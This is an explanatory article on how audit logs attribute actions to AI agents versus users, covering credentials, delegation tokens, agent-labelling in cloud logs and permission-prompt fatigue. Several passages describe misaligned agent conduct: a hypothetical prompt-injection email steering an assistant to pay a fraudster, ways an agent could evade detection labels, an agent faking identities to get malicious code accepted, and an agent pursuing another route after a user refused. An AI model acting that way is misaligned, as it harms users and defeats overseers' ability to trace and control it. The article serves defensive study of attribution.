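# Identity and attribution of actions taken by AI agents

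## How do computer systems decide who did something?

In computing, attribution means establishing which party an action came from. When money leaves an account or a file disappears from a server, an investigator looks up the event in a log and finds the name of a user, service or device. AI agents complicate this. An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it use tools and act on other systems, so a person can ask for a result and leave the steps to the software. Companies already use agents for real transactions, often under accounts they had set up for people. Whether the name in the log still identifies who caused the action depends on mechanisms decades older than language models.

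### One payment, from login to log entry

In the usual model of access control, a guard stands between incoming requests and the resources it protects. In Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World*, the guard decides whether the source of a request, called the principal, may perform a given operation on a given object. A principal is any party that a computer system can name and grant rights to. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system", which is why the term often comes up in arguments about blame.

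One sample access rule in *Practical Principles for Computer Security* (Lampson, 2006) lets Jones pay invoice 432 from account Q34. Suppose Jones is a clerk who makes the payment through a web-based accounting system.

An administrator first enrols Jones by creating an account with an identifier, "jones", and tying to it something that only she should have, such as a password, a phone app or a small hardware key. People generally call any of these a credential, meaning whatever a principal presents to prove who it is or what it may do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for government systems, defines the term more narrowly. NIST's *Glossary* calls the password or key an "authenticator" and keeps "credential" for the record that binds it to an identity. Writing about AI agents usually uses the looser sense.

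When Jones logs in, she claims to be Jones, and authentication tests that claim. If she uses a password, she sends it to the server, which checks it against what it stored. If she uses a hardware key, the server sends a new random value, the key signs it with a private key that stays inside the device, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the value is new each time, an eavesdropper can't log in by replaying an old signature. Either check shows that somebody who controls the password or key is logging in, but we can only infer that it is Jones.

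The server now opens a session so that Jones doesn't have to log in again for every click. It gives her browser a session secret, usually a long random string, which the browser attaches to every later request. When "pay invoice 432" arrives twenty minutes later, the server looks up which login the string belongs to instead of asking for the password again. The guard then authorises the request after finding the rule that allows Jones to make this payment from this account.

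Last, the system writes an entry in its audit log. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US federal agencies, republishes NIST's catalogue of security rules and marks which ones bind which class of system. The rule on log contents in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* has six items, and an entry for Jones might fill them like this:

| What the record must establish | Entry for the payment |
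|---|---|
| Type of event | Invoice payment |
| When | 10:42:07 UTC |
| Where | Accounting server 2 |
| Source | Network address of Jones's laptop |
| Outcome | Success |
| Identities involved | jones; invoice 432; account Q34 |

There is no line for why the payment happened or who decided on it. The reader of the log supplies that part.

If Jones denies having paid the invoice, the question is whether the system provides non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action. The accounting system's own record of the payment is weak evidence, because whoever runs the system could have written it without her. A message authentication code, a checksum that both sides compute with one shared key, has the same weakness, and NIST says it gives no protection against denial. A digital signature is stronger evidence because making one requires the private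 key.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) distinguishes technical non-repudiation, the assurance that a particular private key made a particular signature, from legal non-repudiation, which concerns how well anyone can establish who possessed or controlled that key. The first can be verified mathematically, but the second requires ordinary evidence about offices, laptops and people. NIST's non-repudiation rule requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed the action. FedRAMP applies this rule only to Class D, the class with the longest list of requirements, while it applies the six-item rule on log contents to Classes B, C and D. Many systems therefore keep a name in the log without keeping proof that would hold up if that person denied the action.

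### People, services and devices

Lampson notes that principals are usually people but can also be groups, machines or programs. The part of NIST's catalogue that appears as FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication (IA)* has separate rules for three kinds of actor.

Each human user gets a unique identifier and proves their identity with something they know, have or are. The rule for users also requires the organisation to associate the user's identity with "processes acting on behalf of those users". When Jones starts a browser or a spreadsheet macro, the system records whatever that software does as Jones's action. Identity systems have long treated a person's software as an extension of the person, which did little harm while the software did roughly what the person told it to.

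Services are programs that run without a person operating them, such as a nightly backup or an accounting system's link to the bank. An administrator gives the program a service account, and the program proves its identity with a password or an API key, a long secret string that somebody pastes into its configuration. Cloud systems increasingly identify the workload instead, meaning one particular running process. Under a scheme called SPIFFE, an issuing authority inspects the process and then gives it a certificate that soon expires. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that this authenticates "the container and not the content". A service that relies on the certificate can verify that it is dealing with a trusted process, but not what the process will do next. Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis of 27 million such non-human identities in companies, which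 found 144 for every human one.

Devices are the third kind. A laptop or a printer has a network address, and a better-managed one also has its own certificate. Addresses identify devices poorly because networks lease them to one machine for a while and then give them to another. The catalogue has a rule that administrators log each lease, so that an investigator can work out which machine held an address at a given time.

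The rules are stricter for some actors than for others. FedRAMP requires unique identification of an organisation's users in Classes B, C and D, and of devices in Classes C and D. The catalogue has a matching rule for services, but FedRAMP does not require it in any class.

### What an investigator has to assume

The entry for invoice 432 is, strictly, a fact about what a server received. To treat it as a fact about Jones, an investigator needs four premises, which together make up the stable-actor assumption:

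1. Jones alone holds the credential.
2. Jones chose the action.
3. The party behind the name "jones" stays the same over time.
4. Everything that passed the request along relayed it faithfully.

All four were shaky before anyone built an AI agent.

Formal definitions assume that only one person holds a credential. NIST, for example, says a public-key certificate indicates that the named subscriber has "sole control" of the private key. In practice, offices share passwords, and Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "protection group" for a principal that several individuals use. NIST's remedy is to make each person log in individually before reaching the shared account, so that their individual logins are also recorded. Some accounts have no password at all. Lampson mentions a large company where more than half of the installed database servers had a blank administrator password. Attackers can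 also steal access. In phishing, a counterfeit login page collects the secret. In session hijacking, the attacker takes over the session after the real user has logged in, so even an excellent authenticator does not prevent it.

The premise that a credential's owner chose the action can fail even when nobody has stolen the credential. Suppose Jones is logged in to her bank in one browser window and clicks a link in an email. The page it opens makes her browser send the bank a transfer request, and the browser attaches the session secret as it always does. This attack is known as cross-site request forgery. A bank without a defence against it will log a transfer by Jones, from her laptop and in her session, though she has no idea that it happened. Lampson describes the general pattern as careless or hostile parties giving bad instructions to "good but gullible programs", and adds that it can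 cascade through several levels of gullibility.

A clerk who schedules a program to pay all approved invoices every Friday chooses the rule but not each payment, so the program may make a payment she would have stopped if she had been looking. Designers have tried to tie logins to a user's choice by requiring a deliberate act, such as pressing a button on a hardware key, so that malware cannot log in without the user's knowledge. Pressing the button is decent evidence that someone meant to log in, but weak evidence that they intended everything done in the session over the following hour.

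Under NIST's definition, an identifier is never reassigned to another entity within its context, but the FedRAMP catalogue forbids reuse only for a period that the organisation picks. The username "jones" may therefore belong to a different person next year. Service accounts are even less stable, because the account keeps its name while programmers replace the code behind it. Investigators may not notice how much they rely on an identifier referring to the same entity over time. Anomaly detection, which Shirey defines as a search for activity that differs from an entity's normal behaviour, works only if that normal behaviour lasts.

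The assumption that requests are relayed faithfully gets the least attention. Encryption protects a request from tampering between two machines, but requests also pass through software that can read and rewrite them. An attacker who plants a script in a badly built website can run code with the site's own permissions. A relay can also lose information without any attacker. Many web applications talk to their database through one service account, so the database log records every payment under the application's name, and Jones's name appears only in the application's own log. To trace a payment to her, an investigator has to match the two logs by time, which is possible only if someone kept both.

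Investigators could tolerate these gaps because the failures had familiar causes. Either someone had stolen or borrowed a credential, or a program had done what its author wrote. Investigators could often tell which by checking a second log or the program's source code. An AI agent can violate the assumptions behind attribution even when everyone involved is using the system as intended.

### What an AI agent is made of

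*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes agents from other AI systems by whether they act on decisions the model makes while it is running, so a chatbot that only writes text is not an agent.

An AI agent consists of a model, the software around it, tools and memory. The model is a large set of learned numbers, called weights, that takes in text or images and produces text. The same weights can serve many customers at once. Ordinary software sends the model its instructions, reads its output and carries out the steps the output specifies. Tools are functions that this software makes available, such as sending an email or querying a database. Many are thin wrappers around existing web interfaces, and the most widely adopted standard for connecting them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Memory is whatever carries over from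 step to step, which includes the text given to the model and any notes the software stores for later. By default, many agents start each new session with no memory.

Now suppose Jones delegates the payment to an AI agent. She uploads a scan of the invoice and says "pay this". The software sends the model the image, her words and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to look up the supplier, the software runs the lookup and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, singles out this cycle as a feature of the design because the model may receive new data and context many times within one task. Eventually the model outputs a request to pay a certain sum from account Q34. The surrounding software, which usually holds the credential, sends the request to the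 accounting server, which receives much the same message as it would from any other client program.

The change comes earlier, in how the user authorizes the payment. A scan and two spoken words do not provide what South, describing a click on a "pay" button, calls "a clear, auditable grant of intent", and the agent had to work out the payee, the sum and the account itself.

"The agent did it" is vaguer than "Jones did it" because "the agent" can refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent (its standing instructions and permitted tools), the running workload, and the authority that a person or organisation delegated to it. One configuration can run as thousands of workloads at once. The workload that paid invoice 432 is an agent instance, a single running copy with its own context, memory and task.

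Several parties are involved with that instance. Jones is the user. Her employer is the operator, which deployed the agent and chose its instructions and tools, though for a consumer product the operator might be a software company she has never dealt with directly. The vendor hosts the model and keeps logs tied to its customers' accounts. The accounting system is the relying service, which has to decide whether to accept the request and whose name to record. The remaining parties are the people who wrote what the agent reads. Here that includes the supplier who wrote the invoice and, if the agent also reads Jones's mail, anyone who has her address.

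Identity systems have no settled way to identify such an actor. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last longer than a task, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorisation. Meanwhile, most agents use one of the older kinds of name. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use credentials inherited from people. The last line of the log entry for invoice 432 would then contain either "jones" or the name of a key that other agents also use.

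## Why does an AI agent break the link between a logged action and a person?

Ana manages a small firm's office and has an AI assistant built into her browser. She types "pay the outstanding supplier invoices" and goes into a meeting. When she comes out, her bank's log contains the entry "ana, 14:03, payment of 8,400", and the money is in a fraudster's account. Ana says she never made that payment, but nobody has stolen her password and no program has crashed.

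The case is hypothetical, but agents and their users already do everything in it. Reading the log entry as a fact about Ana relies on the stable-actor assumption, and each of that assumption's four premises (sole possession, choice, a stable party and faithful relaying) fails somewhere between the request and the entry.

### From the request to the log entry

Ana logged in to the bank that morning. The assistant works in the same browser, so its clicks carry her session secret and the bank accepts them as hers. So she no longer had sole possession of the credential when she typed her request. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST write in the agency's *Back to the Future* that people giving agents their own credentials "has quickly become a common pattern". Tang and Saadé (2026) point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that an agent can log in once and then carry out thousands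 of actions while its user does something else.

Ana's instruction leaves out nearly all the details needed to make a payment. The assistant has to work out which invoices are still open, whether two similar ones are duplicates, and where to find the account numbers. Because Ana set only the goal and left the assistant to choose the payments, an investigator who assumes that she chose this one is partly wrong, even if the assistant makes no mistakes.

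Ana asks the assistant to pay the printer. The assistant searches her mail for account numbers and opens a message that appears to come from a printing supplier. According to the message, the supplier has changed banks, and whoever handles payments should use the new details for all open invoices. The assistant follows this text as if Ana had written it, which is an instance of prompt injection. Her request has become a request to pay a stranger, so the assumption that the assistant relays her requests faithfully fails.

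The assistant then starts a sub-agent, a second agent instance created only to make this payment, and gives it a payee name, an account number and a sum, but nothing about the email. The sub-agent fills in the bank's form, reports success and ends about a minute after it began. By then the name "ana" has referred to three parties in one session: Ana herself in the morning, the assistant just after two o'clock, and the sub-agent at 14:03. The assumption that a name refers to one party fails over months when a username is reissued, but here it failed within a day.

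The bank's entry is still accurate, because a request for 8,400 did arrive at 14:03 in Ana's session.

### Five questions inside "who did it?"

When Jones typed in the payment for invoice 432 herself, the answer to almost any version of "who did it?" was Jones, so treating them as one question did little harm. But those versions have different answers for Ana's payment.

| Question | Answer for Ana's payment | Where an investigator would look |
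|---|---|---|
| Which credential did the bank receive? | The secret for Ana's banking session | The bank's log |
| Which running program acted? | A sub-agent that existed for about a minute | Logs of the assistant's maker and the model's vendor |
| Who authorised it? | Ana authorised paying open invoices, but nobody authorised this payee | Ana's conversation with the assistant |
| Whose words caused it? | Ana's, and those of whoever wrote the email | The mailbox, and any record of what the model read |
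| Who must answer for it? | It depends on contracts and law | No log can settle this |

Authority and words need separate rows because they reach the payment by different routes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing two graphs of the same event. A delegation graph shows who passed authority to whom, here from Ana to the assistant to the sub-agent. A provenance graph shows where content came from and where it went, here from the email through the assistant to the payment form. The fraudster decided where the money went but does not appear in the delegation graph. Ana's mailbox belongs in both graphs because the assistant had permission to read it and took the account number from it.

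*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the aim of establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. An investigator could establish all of that about Ana's payment without finding the email.

Who is answerable for the payment is also a separate question. The bank might hold Ana's firm to the payment even if everyone accepts her account of the afternoon, just as an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake that no manager ordered.

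The evidence is also split between organisations. The bank has the session and a network address, while the vendor has the text that went into and out of the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole attribution problem to this split. The party that suffers the harm can't tell which vendor or account was behind the agent, and the vendor can't tell which of its many concurrent sessions a complaint is about. Ana's bank at least has a customer's name to start from. In another case, described in the paper, somebody's badly configured price-monitoring agent floods a company's servers, and the company has only the traffic to work from.

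### Compared with a script, an assistant and a shared account

Ana's firm could have paid its invoices in other ways that also make it harder to trace a logged payment to the person who decided to make it. A script could pay every invoice that someone has marked as approved. A human assistant, Ben, could pay them under his own login. Or five people could share a login called "accounts".

| | Script | Human assistant | Shared account | AI agent |
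|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interprets a goal | No, its author fixed the rule | Yes, and can explain it later | Each person behind it does | Yes, and a rerun may go differently |
| Chooses tools while working | Only as its code provides | Yes, often under his own logins | Yes, within the account's rights | Yes, often under its user's rights |
| Runs as short-lived copies | Often, but the code remains | No | No | Often, each with its own context |
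| Passes work along many hops | Along a path set in advance | To people with names | The log doesn't show it | To sub-agents it may create during the task |
| Shares a device with others | Yes, each usually with a known owner | Sometimes | Often | Yes, and may use several devices at once |

The largest difference from older automation is that an AI agent interprets its input. Tang and Saadé note that with earlier systems, such as trading bots and ad-buying platforms, an observer could mostly list the decision logic, permitted actions and ways of failing at design time. After an incident, an investigator could read the code or run it again on the same input. Rerunning Ana's assistant may prove little because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs. On a second run, the assistant might ignore the email and pay the printer.

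Ben also interprets goals, and the same email might well have fooled him. But he could explain afterwards why he trusted it, and an investigator could check his explanation against his inbox. An investigator can also ask the assistant, but its answer is newly generated text, and the assistant may have kept no record of the task to base it on.

It is also harder to say whose goal an agent was pursuing. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists six things that shape that goal: the training data, the examples and rewards used to teach the model acceptable behaviour, further training on tasks with checkable answers, the system prompt, the user's prompt, and the environment. Ana wrote only the user's prompt. Arbel and colleagues conclude that such a system is best described as having its own goals. That conclusion is contestable, but even if it is wrong, an investigator who reads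 only Ana's prompt will miss most of what shaped the payment.

An agent's choice of tools at run time creates a problem for permissions. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can stay within its rights and still act against its user's wishes. Ana's session included the right to pay anyone, so the payment to the fraudster passed every check. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) similarly observes that operating system permissions "assume stable principals and stable intent". Ben could misuse his access in the same way, so this is partly the old problem of the trusted insider. But an agent also makes it uncertain which steps a task will involve. If a script had read Ana's mail, its code would show the instruction to do so. The assistant decided to read her mail during the task, so only a record of that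 run would show that it did.

That record is harder to find when an agent copies itself or passes work to other agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody will acknowledge the copy of the assistant identified in the logs. The story is fiction, but the scale is not far-fetched. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose maker advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. By contrast, if someone misuses the "accounts" login at Ana's firm, there are only five people to interview, and all of them can probably still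 be found.

When a username isn't informative, investigators often rely on the device instead. This works poorly for agents. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Communication Networks* that several agents may share one laptop, while one agent may use several devices, sessions and network connections at the same time. They argue against permanently tying an agent's identity to an address, a device or a model instance, because all of these can change while the agent continues its task. Giving every short-lived copy a lasting identity also has drawbacks, because it adds complexity and reduces privacy.

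### Is any of this new?

Every step in Ana's case has a precedent without AI. Managers have given secretaries their passwords. Fraudsters send accounts clerks emails about changed bank details. Clerks hand work to temporary staff without explaining where the figures came from. Web applications use one database account for all their users, so the database's logs don't show which user made a change.

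Fisher and Galluzzo write in the NIST post that many of the problems with agents are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Their examples include shared credentials, long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them, access rights much broader than the task, and approval prompts that users click through without reading. They recommend giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates it, and note that much of the technology for this already exists.

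Some engineers go further and suggest that existing standards can already cover agents. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops internet standards, defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model. That would put it among the processes that schemes such as SPIFFE already identify. One of the draft's co-authors writes in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." Even South, whose white paper calls agents fundamentally different from traditional software, accepts that an agent requesting something from an outside service acts as a client application, and that the established rules for such applications apply.

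Chocron and colleagues also concede that agents "are not inherently more anonymous than humans", because agents act through many of the same accounts and networks and leave many of the same traces. Investigators have the same difficulty linking actions to human attackers.

The objection refutes some of the broader claims about agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports workshop participants' view that current logging is built on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each online action. That is too strong, since logs have long recorded service accounts as well. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity infrastructure for agents must be designed from first principles. Ana's case only partly supports this. If the assistant and the sub-agent had each had their own credentials tied to Ana, the bank could have used existing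 standards to learn a good deal about which program was acting and for whom.

Surapani and colleagues make a narrower argument that holds up. They grant that none of the security principles they apply is new, but argue that the combination of conditions is: several parties with authority, a planner that behaves probabilistically, tools that it discovers as it goes, and untrusted content that influences its decisions. In older systems these conditions usually occurred separately. A script with broad access didn't take instructions from the mail it processed unless its author had made a mistake, and if a clerk read the mail, someone could question the clerk. Ana's assistant has the script's access and speed but can be persuaded by what it reads, as a clerk can, and all four assumptions failed during one routine errand.

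The volume of agent activity may also make it harder to trace actions to a person. Chocron and colleagues say existing methods are sufficient for individual incidents, because investigators can combine platform records, payment trails and legal orders to identify the operator. They doubt that these methods can handle the volume when one operator runs many agents and one task spawns several more. They compare this with reports of software vulnerabilities, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew. This evidence comes from a neighbouring field, so it makes an overload of agent investigations plausible but does not show that one has occurred.

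Better credentials don't show whose words caused the payment. Suppose Ana's firm had followed the NIST advice and the bank's log now read "sub-agent 3, for assistant 12, for ana". That would answer the questions about the credential and the program, and most of the question about authority. But the sub-agent would still have had permission to pay suppliers, and the entry would not mention the email. A rule limiting payments to accounts Ana had registered beforehand would have stopped the fraud by taking the choice of account away from the agent. Asking Ana to approve each payment would give that choice back to her, if she checked the account number. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that frequent requests train users to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. If Ana did that, the log would record her approval of a payment she had not examined.

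## Can a log tell a user from the user's agent?

Ana's bank recorded her assistant's payment under the name "ana" because the assistant was using her session. This is called impersonation. The agent acts with the user's own credential, so the record shows only the user. Under delegation, the agent acts under its own name with authority the user granted, so the record can show both. Whether a log can distinguish Ana from her assistant therefore depends mostly on how someone set up the assistant's access before the payment.

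### Acting as the user or for the user

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) gives the usual definitions of impersonation and delegation. It is an internet standard for trading one access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission, for another. When A impersonates B, A is "indistinguishable from B" to any service that receives the token. When B delegates to A, A keeps a separate identity, and the token typically names both B, whose rights it carries, and A, who is using them. The bank's entry would then read "assistant 12, for ana" instead of "ana". Adding a sub-agent requires a nested version of the same token.

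Limiting what a token permits doesn't turn impersonation into delegation. The standard allows an impersonation token that works only once. If Ana's assistant had held one, the fraudster could have taken only one payment, but the bank would still have recorded Ana as the payer. The server that issued the token might have information about the assistant, although the standard doesn't require it to, so an investigator who finds no sign of the assistant in the bank's log could check the issuer's log.

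Impersonation is the easy default because the bank already accepts Ana's session, so nobody has to change anything. Delegation requires someone to register the assistant as a party with its own credential, an authorisation server to issue a token naming both parties, and the bank's software to read both names and log them. An employer that runs all of these systems can arrange that. Ana's bank doesn't control which assistant she installs, which is why NIST considers consumer services the harder case. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is in the early stages of work on authenticators for agents that would be tied to a user's identity. NIST expects people to keep handing over their credentials until the secure method is also the easy one.

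Information about delegation can also be lost when an agent connects to an older system. South describes a gateway that accepts a detailed agent token and exchanges it for the plain API key the old system expects. This lets a company connect agents to that system without rewriting it. But the old system's log will contain only the key's name, so an investigator also needs the gateway's log.

### What five common arrangements leave in the log

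The entries below are hypothetical. Tom is a developer who runs a coding agent on his laptop.

| How the agent gets access | Likely entry | Who could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives it her password | ana logged in; ana paid 8,400 | Ana, the agent, or anyone else who has the password |
| It uses a long-lived API key | key "payments-2" paid 8,400 | Any person or program with a copy of the key |
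| It presents a bearer token | ana, through app "assistant", paid 8,400 | Whoever holds the token before it expires |
| It runs under Tom's local account | tom deleted folder "reports" | Tom, the agent, or another program that Tom started |
| It works in Ana's logged-in browser | ana paid 8,400 | Ana, the agent, or someone who stole the session |

If Ana shares her password with the agent, even the login record doesn't show which of them logged in, because the agent can log in again next week without her. She may not have planned to share it. The Model Context Protocol has an elicitation feature for asking a user for more information during a task. It can help clear up a vague instruction, but NIST warns that someone could also use it to ask for a password. The protocol's documentation advises against using it for sensitive information.

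According to NIST, people often leave API keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. A thief may even have taken the key from the same log that an investigator is reading.

The bearer token produces the most informative entry in the table, since it can identify both the user and the app. But a bearer token works for whoever presents it. If a thief copies it, the bank will record the thief's requests under the names of Ana and her assistant. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) as one remedy. The app signs each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key that the issuer tied to the token. A copied token is then useless without the private key. Delegation needs similar protection, because otherwise the log will attribute a thief's actions to the agent named in the stolen token.

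Tom's coding agent has no login of its own, so it runs on his laptop under his name, like any other software he starts. If he has stored credentials for a cloud service there, the agent can use those too, so its actions can be mistaken for his in the cloud provider's log as well as the laptop's. NIST adds that agents on people's own machines are hard to keep in a central register. It recommends confining them to a sandbox, a restricted environment where an agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the machine.

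Browser agents are the hardest agents for a service to distinguish from users. They click the same buttons as the user and don't use the interfaces where a service would normally check an app's token. South concludes that telling their actions from the user's is "nearly impossible".

The NIST post argues that these practices undermine non-repudiation, because the agent may do things that the user neither fully understood nor agreed to. Ana can't use the bank's log to show that she didn't make the fraudulent payment, since a payment she made herself would have left the same entry. She could also make a payment, regret it and blame the assistant, and the bank couldn't use its log to disprove her claim. NIST is most concerned about financial transactions and the sharing of health information, where firms need to be able to rule out both possibilities.

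Surveys suggest that many companies use several of these arrangements at once. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the organisations covered, 43% ran agents on shared service accounts, 31% let them operate under a human user's identity, and 52% used workload identities. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), which covers the same survey, adds that 36% assigned agents a dedicated identity and 12% weren't sure what they used. Overall, 68% could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity.

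In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted with the identity company Strata, only 28% of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments. Aembit and Strata both sell products for the problem these surveys measure, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The 31% figure might even be too low, because a security department may not know about every assistant employees have added to their browsers.

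### Labelling the agent in a cloud log

A company can distinguish a user's actions from an agent's before every agent has its own credential. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates this on Amazon Web Services (AWS) by separating an engineer's commands from those of a coding agent on the engineer's laptop. Both normally get access by assuming a role, a set of permissions that AWS grants temporarily. In the format that AWS documents for CloudTrail, its audit log, an ordinary entry for a role gives the role's name, the account, the session's start time and whether the login used a second factor, none of which distinguishes the engineer from the agent.

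Steele's method relies on something that coding agents already do. When an agent starts another program, it passes along environment variables, which are named values that the new program can read. Claude Code sets one containing its session identifier, and Codex and Amp, two other coding agents, set similar ones containing a thread identifier. The label gets from there to the log in four steps:

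1. The agent runs an AWS command, and the AWS command-line tool calls Steele's helper program to get credentials.
2. The helper looks for the agents' environment variables and reports what it finds to an identity provider, the server that vouches for users.
3. The identity provider checks that the report came from a genuine copy of the helper, then issues a signed token with claims (statements inside the token) about the user, the agent and the agent's session.
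4. AWS accepts the token and copies those claims into CloudTrail.

The third step used to be the difficult one, because an agent running under the engineer's account could tamper with the helper and make it report that no agent was present. Steele uses App Attest, which Apple added to macOS this year, to let a server verify that a request came from an untampered copy of a particular app. The helper also encrypts the credentials it stores on disk and ties the encryption to the result of the agent check, so an agent can't simply use credentials that the helper obtained for the human.

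In the sample CloudTrail entry, the user is "aidan", the agent is "amp", and a long identifier points to one Amp thread. The entry also contains the laptop's serial number and a field showing that the agent's presence was inferred from environment variables. If the agent deleted a storage bucket, an investigator could trace the log entry to the conversation in which the agent decided to do so, provided someone had kept that conversation.

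Steele calls the detection "best-effort". A malicious agent could start the AWS tool with no variables set and detach it from its parent process, so that the log entry looks like a human's. App Attest doesn't prevent this, because it verifies the helper's code and not the variables that the code reads. So the label "amp" is decent evidence that an agent was involved, but a missing label is much weaker evidence that a person typed the command. An engineer could also set the variable by hand to blame an agent. An investigator might catch that by checking whether the command appears in the agent's transcript.

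These gaps matter little in a company where neither engineers nor agents have a reason to disguise who made a request, and Steele presents the tool as a way to improve operations rather than as a security control. Steele adds that a company could use the label to allow a request from a human and refuse the same request from an agent. That would make the label less reliable, because an agent that is refused often looks for another route, and here it could repeat the request with no variables set. Some agents have already disguised themselves. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which an agent created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code.

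A company doesn't have to rely on an agent to identify itself if it moves the agent out of the user's session. AWS sells virtual desktops on which agents operate office software by clicking and typing. It has added a form of delegated login to them, according to a Korean news report, *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026). The agent gets the employee's permissions, but the company's identity service authenticates the employee and the agent separately, and the work record names both. AWS's service also captures the screen before each action, so an auditor can replay the session. This would work for the accounting software in Ana's office, but not for an assistant she installed in her own browser.

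### What a click on "allow" proves

Ana's firm could also leave the assistant in her session and make it ask before each payment. The record would then show that "ana" approved a payment of 8,400 at 14:02. This proves only that someone or something pressed a button while a certain text was on the screen. If the assistant controls the same browser, it might be able to press the button itself. South describes a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends the request and a message about the proposed action to a device the user logs in with, such as a phone. An agent confined to the browser can't answer a request sent to the phone.

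Even when the user personally approves a request, the agent may do something they didn't expect. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee approved a request expecting one thing, and the agent did something else. Another refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South also describes, addresses the first problem for purchases by having the user sign a record of the specific purchase when they approve it. That would tie Ana's approval to a payee and a sum, but it wouldn't show that she had checked the account number.

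Of the 107 practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

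Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the figures are better evidence than an approval rate, because there was a right answer and most people got it wrong. Fatigue also affects approvals on a separate device. NIST compares agent prompts to a known attack in which criminals send login requests to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one.

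Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the excessive ones. Another group, who first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, let through about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

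In those 133 cases, the agent had proposed actions outside the task and the users had let them go ahead. An auditor reading the approvals would conclude that the users had wanted the actions. An approval is fair evidence that a person had the chance to stop an action, but much weaker evidence that the action was their idea.

Evidence of fatigue is less clear in code review, a slower kind of approval. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the researchers didn't directly measure code quality, and the agents may have improved. A follow-up,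 *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), describes the shift as small and suggests it may not appear in the wording of review comments, half of which are 11 words or shorter. An auditor therefore probably couldn't identify careless approvals by reading the comments.

Asking less often might produce better evidence. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are presumably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. NIST mentions similar "flight plans" as a way to reduce fatigue. However, a user who approves a plan still leaves the agent to choose the individual steps.

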